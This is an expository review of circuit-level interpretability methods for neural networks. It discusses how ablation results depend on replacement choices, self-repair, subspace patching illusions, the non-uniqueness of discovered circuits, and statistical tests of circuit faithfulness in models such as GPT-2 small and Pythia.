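Suppose components A and B, each either on or off, together produce a logit difference of 4. Their effects might add, with each contributing 2. Either one alone might produce the full 4 (OR), or both might be needed to produce any difference (AND).

| Intervention | A and B add up | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
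| Both on, remove A | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Both on, remove B | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Both on, remove both | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Both off, restore A | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| Both off, restore B | +2 | +4 | 0 |

With OR, removing one component at a time suggests that neither does anything. With AND, each seems responsible for the whole 4-point effect, so the two effects sum to 8. If f(a, b) is the output, with 1 for a component that is on and 0 for one that is off, removing A measures f(1,1) − f(0,1), and restoring A with B off measures f(1,0) − f(0,0). These are equal only if A makes the same difference whether B is on or off.

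Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the OR case to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so removing one at a time reveals no cause. Similarly, two neurons in a network might each be enough to push a third close to the top of its range, and removing either would then barely change the third. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where contributions usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. Researchers had, however, found backup components, which are like a rock that arrives second and would break the bottle only if the first were removed.

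Ablation can also miss a component that matters only to an intermediate step. Mueller borrows the example of a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. So the outcome of a chain of causes may not depend on the first cause.

Something similar had happened with a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The circuit included a feature for the next item in a sequence but none that fed into it, because the search had kept only features that changed the final answer. Mueller repeated the search, scoring features by their effect on the next-item feature instead, and found earlier features for particular numbers, for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences.

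### Changing the replacement rule

To score a whole circuit, researchers have to make many choices about how to ablate everything else. Miller and colleagues list six:

- how large the units are;
- whether to replace a unit's whole output or only what it sends along one connection;
- which replacement value to use;
- whether to intervene at every token or only at some;
- whether to remove activity from a normal run or restore it to an altered one;
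- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. Its original score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads, with each token position treated separately. They varied whether they ablated heads or single connections, whether they used mean or resample ablation, and whether they ablated at particular tokens or all of them. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating heads. At particular tokens, the version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, the median was well over 100%. A score above 100% is a mismatch, because the circuit then favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating at every token lowered the scores, and some methods gave results below 0%, meaning the circuit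 favoured the wrong name.

The score even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 2 and 5. Averaging first gives 3.5 out of 4, or about 88%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 71%, which average 136%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores on the real data as well. The percentages also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. A circuit can have an average close to 100% without matching the model on many prompts, because overshooting on some can offset undershooting on others.

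Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different replacements test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, so the connection seems essential. Which circuit is correct depends on whether the task includes working out the position.

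That defence doesn't cover every result. The indirect-object score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and that number isn't part of the task.

### When later components compensate

The 5% drop that Wang and colleagues saw after removing all three name movers is an example of self-repair. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which might lead it to develop backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

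Researchers gave a language model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's effect in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated, including through resulting changes in later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since ablation also keeps later layers from using the layer's output.

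After the group ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text and defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing the head raised the right token's logit.

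Part of this repair happens without any other component changing what it does. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

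Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects and the logit falls by only 0.3. Both 1 and 0.3 are correct measures of the head's importance, but an ablation reports only the net effect of 0.3.

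Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for circuit research, because researchers mostly need to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when repair hides part of their effect. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is incomplete, but less convincing for narrow sets of prompts like the indirect-object sentences, where repair was nearly total. Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated, so they do more than compensate for ablated heads.

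Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues, citing Otchy and colleagues (2015), describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but permanent damage to the region disrupted it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disturbed the circuits that receive the region's signals, which made the region look more necessary than it was. Ablating part of a neural network is more like the sudden silencing, because the weights stay fixed and so the model can't adapt. Part of a large drop in performance may therefore come from later components receiving input unlike any they had in training.

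### Patching a single direction

A head or layer can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers often want to patch only part of its activity. They choose a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and replace only the activity along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as expected even if the direction doesn't affect the output that way when the model runs normally.

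Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units hold x, 0 and x, and their weights to the output are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs this network on the input 1 and patches in activity from a run on the input 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the second doesn't differ at all. The patch spreads that difference over both units, adding 2 to each, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 because the patch uses variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is otherwise dormant. This is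 the same output the researcher would see if the direction stored the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in this MLP that carries the position of the names, using distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for its effect on the output. Patching the best direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly improved the model's performance.

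The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. Dropping the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to give the wrong name the higher logit on average, and still removed 127.5% after the same correction.

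In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed distributed alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that a network's activity naturally varies in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually lie partly in those dimensions. To show this, they applied the correction to the third unit of the toy network, which everybody agrees carries the signal. The patched output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct unit.

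However, that result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues left the rest of the direction at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length one. At length one the output is 5, so the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one hidden direction that can affect it. So the toy network can't be used to settle the argument. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the network's labels are artificial, since a different choice of axes would swap them.

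The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search failed to find anything, because the patch flipped at most 4.2% of the model's answers, compared with about 85% in some of their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the position signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely flips the answer by itself.

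Both groups expect the effect to be common, and they now disagree mostly about what it means. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about structure already latent in the network. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating components stores the signal that passes between them, but they allow that the layer in their result may contain two representations that normally cancel out. On either reading, the layer as a whole does not pass on the position signal in normal runs. Patching the whole layer is therefore an important check on a direction found by optimisation.

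### When the replacement gives away the answer

The replacement activity can itself push the model toward an answer. Miller and colleagues give an example from a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated everything, the model scored about 33%, which is chance. When they resample-ablated everything, it scored 0%, because the replacement activity came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model toward a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, so the test measured more than the loss of information.

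Replacement activity can also point to the right answer. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that estimates motion in film clips. Its wiring follows a map of real fly neurons, and it has 604 adjustable connections, each standing for all the contacts from one type of cell to another. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's behaviour with all the others ablated. A set passed if, on at least six of eight test clips of moving stripes, it gave a direction within 45° of the full model's and a response between half and twice as strong, without runaway activity.

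With zero ablation, the search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models tested. Dhawan then replaced each removed connection with its own average current during the same clip. This time the search found sets that seemed to be enough in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of the 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the part of the model that reads out the motion. In the other 13, no visual input could have reached the output through the supposed circuit. The average currents differed from clip to clip, so they carried information about the motion and supplied it directly to the output.

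Dhawan therefore made the main comparisons with averages from separate clips, in which the stripes moved in other directions. The choice of average mattered less for individual connections. On the main test of motion, about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same with either kind of average. The leak distorted the results most when hundreds of connections were replaced at once, which is also how researchers usually measure the faithfulness of a circuit.

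An earlier version of the scoring rule also caused problems because it counted a set of connections as successful if the set kept more than 80% of the output, with no upper limit. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but some produced over 1,000 times the normal output, and none of the sets checked reproduced more than two of the eight clips.

### What an ablation supports

A careful ablation supports a statement such as "on these prompts, replacing this head's output with its average lowers the logit difference by 1.2". If statistical tests of knockouts show that the drop is larger than chance would produce, the head matters under those conditions. The result can also rule out any account on which the replacement should have made no difference. If the score doesn't change, the head may be irrelevant, another component may do the same job, or the replacement may have preserved the information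 that matters.

Even a large effect can have more than one explanation. In real flies, the T4 and T5 cells detect motion. When Dhawan silenced them in 50 trained versions of flyvis, 40 could reproduce no more than two of the eight clips. This could mean that the model uses these cells to compute motion. But they also supply 8 of the 34 inputs to the model's readout, and losing those inputs could be enough to cause the failure.

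Restoring activity helps fill some of these gaps. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two experiments noising and denoising. Noising puts activity from an altered prompt into a normal run and tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts normal activity into a run on the altered prompt and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other, as the table of AND and OR shows.

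They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone does not restore "Peace".

The neuron's restored activity comes from a run in which both words were present and the head was working, so it already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the answer this way therefore doesn't show that the neuron produces it alone. Late components pass this test easily for the same reason. At the extreme, restoring the whole residual stream after the last layer always brings back the original answer, but doesn't show how the model computed it.

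The two experiments are most useful together. If noising a component breaks the behaviour but denoising it doesn't restore the behaviour, the component probably works jointly with others, as in the AND case. If denoising restores the behaviour but noising doesn't break it, that suggests an alternative route, as in the OR case. When there are no matched prompts, Mueller recommends a similar pairing, which is to ablate a component when it is active and inject high activity when it isn't.

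A component can fail both tests and still be part of the mechanism. Suppose a model gets the right answer if A and B are both working, or if D and E are. Removing A does nothing, because D and E are enough. Restoring A alone also does nothing, because B is still missing. A's role appears only when researchers change several components together, for example by removing A and D. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, so nobody can test every set. Mueller suggests building up sets greedily, one component at a time, and using varied inputs on which components that usually act alike behave differently.

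## Can several circuits or algorithms fit the same evidence?

Researchers can test every possible circuit in a network of only a few neurons, and when they do, they usually find many explanations that pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine it uniquely. For example, if an output equals a × b × x, then a and b are not identifiable from data on x and the output, because only their product affects the output. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the agreed tests.

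XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1, check whether only B is 1, and output 1 if either check passes.

| A, B | OR | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
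| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures produce the same last column, so we can't tell from the outputs which one a network uses. The intermediate columns differ, so looking inside the network should help, but a neuron's activity can take many values, and we have to choose the threshold above which it counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activity on the four rows is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The neuron computes OR if the threshold is 0.25 and AND if it is 0.75.

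### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on XOR and similar functions. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They compared two ways to explain a network. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then work out what its parts compute, much as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object task. In "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps.

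For the circuit-first route, the group ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of those 85, the group listed the ways of reading the neurons as logic gates, requiring every gate to be consistent with the gates that feed it. This gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

For the algorithm-first route, the researchers tried two of the 56 XOR formulas that could have fitted a network of this depth. They looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each formula's intermediate gates. To test a match, they set a gate to the value it takes on another input, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the formula and the network still gave the same output. Both formulas passed every time, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

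The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these totals imply. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may contain two copies of a step, just as GPT-2 small has backup name movers. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ by only an edge or two. The conflict between algorithms is harder to explain in these ways. In other respects the totals are too low, because the group tried only two formulas and, on the circuit-first route, never let a gate span several neurons.

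As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. Keeping only the sparsest explanations did not narrow them to one. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. A language model performs many tasks, which might leave fewer possible explanations, but it is also far larger than these networks.

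The group also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 working circuits there. Each one, combined with all of the earlier layers, forms a working circuit for the whole network. This shows that the problem can occur in a larger network, but all the variation they found was in a tiny part of it.

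### Rival circuits in a language model

The usual method of finding a circuit in a language model would not reveal a second circuit that fits the same evidence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this method assumes a single mechanism for the task and cannot return more than one circuit.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that do the same task. Their method learns which edges of GPT-2 small to keep. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. They set all the other edges to zero, so each circuit had to do the task by itself. They call a circuit that can do this a "sheaf". On the indirect-object task, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name higher every time, but they shared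 only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid realisation among many and shouldn't be called *the* mechanism. They also argue mathematically that other valid circuits are to be expected. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's output is the sum over its edges, and forty edges have about a trillion subsets. If every subset's total effect on one logit difference lies between −100 and 100, at least two subsets must agree to within a billionth. If the right name leads by a margin γ, changing every logit by less than γ/2 can't alter the answer, so differences that small don't affect accuracy. The full theorem leaves out the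 normalisation step that rescales the residual stream, and it treats the edges' effects as approximately linear. It also concerns accuracy, which is a much easier standard to meet than matching the model's exact logits on thousands of prompts.

The experiments suggest that the overlap between circuits depends heavily on the standard used to select them. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of indirect-object circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits were selected for getting the right name. When they were selected for matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. Chen and colleagues think the extra agreement comes from edges that serve the output in general and not the task. They may be right, but the overlap could also be higher because fewer circuits can pass a stricter test.

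Their evidence against a common core is mixed as well. Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits used 7,382 different edges and had 11 in common. Yet those 11 edges alone got over 90% of the answers right. The group narrowed them down to three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. These three scored 86.7%. When the group barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. It succeeded only when the group split the sentences by which name came first and searched for a separate circuit for each order.

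The three-edge circuit probably works by a shortcut. Wang and colleagues had identified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of any name it attends to. The small circuit removes the inputs that normally determine where the head attends, so its attention should be spread about evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If so, the circuit gets most answers right by a method that the full model, with the head's attention intact, doesn't use, and its accuracy in isolation shows only that these edges can do the task.

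### Changing the analyst's choices

Two careful analysts may also find different circuits without looking for alternatives. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's "general logic". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often two analysts using the same tool on the same model would file different statements of that logic.

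Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, varying seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of the replacement activity, the score, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from published work. One search objective crashed every time, which reduced the planned 18,480 combinations to 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then classified each circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed.

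The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. If ten analyses split evenly between two statements, F is 1 − 40/90, or about 56%. Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and lies mainly in the early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it is sparse and lies mainly in the late layers. Using the same score in every analysis lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other choice, but only to 59.4%.

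Much of this disagreement comes from the circuits' size. They ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and all 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits was 38.2% on the same comparison, so the real ones carry some information about where the task is done, but not much. Mahale proposes that an interpretation be filed only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it, or 90% or 95% under stricter versions. None of the statements tested, even the simplest, reached the 80% threshold.

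I put more weight on the 27.1% than on the headline figure. A third of the surviving circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits that small chose the right name about 51% of the time, barely above chance. Few researchers would present one as an explanation of the task. They survived largely because almost every circuit passed on one of the four scores, and that score accounted for 52% of the final set. The study also covers only one model and one task. A planned repeat on Pythia-160M, another small language model, had not been run.

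Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that a comparison of circuits can depend on even smaller details. They trained models to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A typical problem is to prove "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. A program generated the problems from fixed rules, with random names and irrelevant premises, so the researchers knew exactly which reasoning each problem required.

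Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, to see whether they used the same attention heads. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the circuit. On problems that both models solved, the lists had an average overlap of 0.67, which is the overlap between two lists of ten that share eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If dozens of heads tie in both models, this rule puts the same low-numbered heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu kept the same circuits and scores but broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about one shared head for every two pairs of lists.

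Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, almost the same as a random baseline. The results of repeated searches of a single model overlapped by 0.78–0.80, but this is weak evidence of reliability in the sparse model, where random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77.

Some findings did hold up. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented the heads differently, though they note that this doesn't mean the searches found the same components. They also removed the parts of the sparse model's circuits used for combined rules but not for separate ones. Accuracy on combined problems fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the problem, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. This is evidence of what the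 removed parts do that doesn't depend on a list of top heads.

Sheng and Fu recommend that every circuit study report:

- which graph it extracted, by what rule and with what threshold;
- how it scored components and broke ties;
- what a random baseline scores;
- whether it treated a head's queries and keys as one node or two;
- whether its claim concerns heads, connections or something else;
- any negative controls and tests of where the result stops holding.

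### Different circuits, same mechanism?

One reply is that the rival circuits are versions of the same explanation, so researchers have identified the mechanism up to an equivalence class. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D … A B C, the answer is D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and extracted 75 circuits.

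In the largest model, two circuits from different bands overlapped by only 37% on average, but two from the same band overlapped by just 39%, so most of the apparent specialisation was noise. When the group added the edges unique to one band to a core of edges found in every band, this helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band the edges came from. In every model but the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for almost all of the circuits' accuracy. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the method detected it.

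Mahale disputes that this covers the indirect-object circuits. If they were interchangeable, they should get the same prompts right and wrong. Any two of them agreed on 60% of prompts, but their accuracies would produce nearly all of that agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where the circuits were about 95% accurate, so weak circuits can't fully explain the low kappa.

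This shows that Mahale's circuits aren't strictly interchangeable, but not that they contain different mechanisms. Two circuits could share the main steps but lack different minor parts, and so fail on different prompts. The same calculation also weakens one of Makou and colleagues' results. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, but the circuits were right 88–96% of the time. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of examples if both were 88% accurate, and on 92% if both were 96% accurate. The transfer of edges between bands is therefore much better evidence for a shared mechanism than this agreement is.

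To use this reply, researchers also need a rule for which explanations are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of two models by changing parts outside the circuit, then check whether the models can be distinguished by their variants' internal activity. On a scale where 1 means they can't be distinguished, models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average for the indirect-object task, and pairs from different families scored 0.13. But the method relies on earlier studies to identify which parts lie outside the circuit, so it can't determine which circuit is right.

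An equivalence class can be too broad to be useful. If we treated all 56 XOR formulas as equivalent, the answer would be unique, but we would learn only that the network computes XOR, which we already knew.

### When the heads change but the algorithm stays

Another reply is that researchers should expect agreement about the algorithm but not about the exact parts. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence just as head 11.0 began promoting it more strongly, and the model's performance barely changed.

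Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object algorithm into three steps and measured each step's contribution relative to everything else that could have affected the same stage. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift dramatically during training or between models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. A description based on types of heads therefore held true for longer than any list of individual heads.

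Mahale's results don't contradict this, because they only locate processing roughly, in early or late layers, and don't identify the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues' results are a more serious difficulty, since two different algorithms passed the same test in the same network. Tigges and colleagues tracked one proposed algorithm without comparing it with a rival, so their scores show that it kept fitting, but another might have fitted as well. They also caution that they studied simple tasks in one family of models, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

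### Prediction and control

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe a moving body with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motion. Similarly, an explanation of a network may not need to be the only one if it lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. Wu and colleagues defended their patched directions partly on these grounds.

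This is reasonable when the explanations agree on everything the user needs them for. The two theories of mechanics agree on every experiment, whereas rival circuits have to agree only on the prompts and interventions in the test. Mahale's circuits made their mistakes on different prompts, so they would lead to different predictions of when the model will fail. Someone who wants to stop a model from doing something also has to know about every route that could restore the ability, including backups like those for the name movers, and finding one faithful circuit doesn't identify them all.

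## How reliable are the methods that find circuits?

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit by hand. Researchers now mostly use software that scores a model's edges and returns those that seem to matter for a task. We can check this software by comparing its results with chance, repeating the measurements, and trying it on models whose circuits we already know.

### How automated discovery works

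ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts at the model's output and works backwards. For each edge, it swaps in activity from an altered prompt and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, it removes the edge. The researcher has to choose the threshold, and a higher one gives a smaller circuit.

This is slow, because GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges and each one needs its own run on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses calculus to find the slope at each edge, meaning how quickly the score would change if the activity there changed slightly:

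estimated effect = (activity on altered prompt − activity on original prompt) × slope

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant. Suppose a component's activity is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the score equals the activity up to a maximum of 1. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But at an activity of 3 the score has levelled off, so the slope is 0 and so is the estimate. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) instead averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. In this example, the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in activity, −3, gives the correct effect of −1.

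Both methods then average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. They score each edge as if the rest of the model stayed the same, so the scores can be wrong for edges that work together or can substitute for each other.

### Comparing circuits with chance

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two belong to small transformers that a compiler called Tracr built from known programs, so their circuits are known exactly. The other four are circuits that researchers discovered in trained models:

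- the indirect-object circuit;
- a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73;
- an induction circuit, which repeats earlier text, so that "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" continues with "ley";
- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

The induction and docstring circuits come from tiny models that have attention heads but no MLPs.

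A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be surprising were that hypothesis true. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score s(C) with the full model's score s(M) on each prompt. The null hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to be higher:

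|P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < 0.1

The circuit should therefore outscore the model on 40–60% of prompts. The indirect-object circuit did so on 24%, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%, so all four failed. The compiled circuits always score exactly the same as their models, so neither outscores the other, and Shi and colleagues designed the test to pass circuits in this case. The test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit fails if it scores slightly below the model on every prompt but passes if it scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half.

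For the independence test, Shi and colleagues removed each circuit and ran the rest of the model. The null hypothesis was that the remainder's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores, as they should be if the circuit performed the whole task. The induction circuit passed (p = 0.67), but the other three discovered circuits failed, with p-values of 0.01 or less, so some information relevant to their tasks lay outside them.

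The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges. To estimate how much removing an unnecessary edge typically changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change. They repeated this at least 1,000 times per circuit. The null hypothesis for each original edge is that, at least 90% of the time, removing it changes the score more than removing an added edge does. A circuit fails if they can reject this hypothesis for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

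| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass, by design | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is uncertain because the paper's main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that only the induction and compiled circuits passed the minimality test.

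The failures are more informative than the passes, because a circuit can pass only because the test had too little data. A circuit that outscored the model on 5 of 20 prompts would pass the equivalence test (p ≈ 0.13), but one that did so on 25 of 100 would fail. Regulators avoid this problem with generic drugs by making the manufacturer reject the hypothesis that the generic and the original differ by more than a set margin. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The induction dataset has only 40 passages, which may have helped that circuit pass.

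A failure can be minor, so it helps to know how far a circuit is from the ideal. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit without much loss of faithfulness, so both circuits are larger than they need to be.

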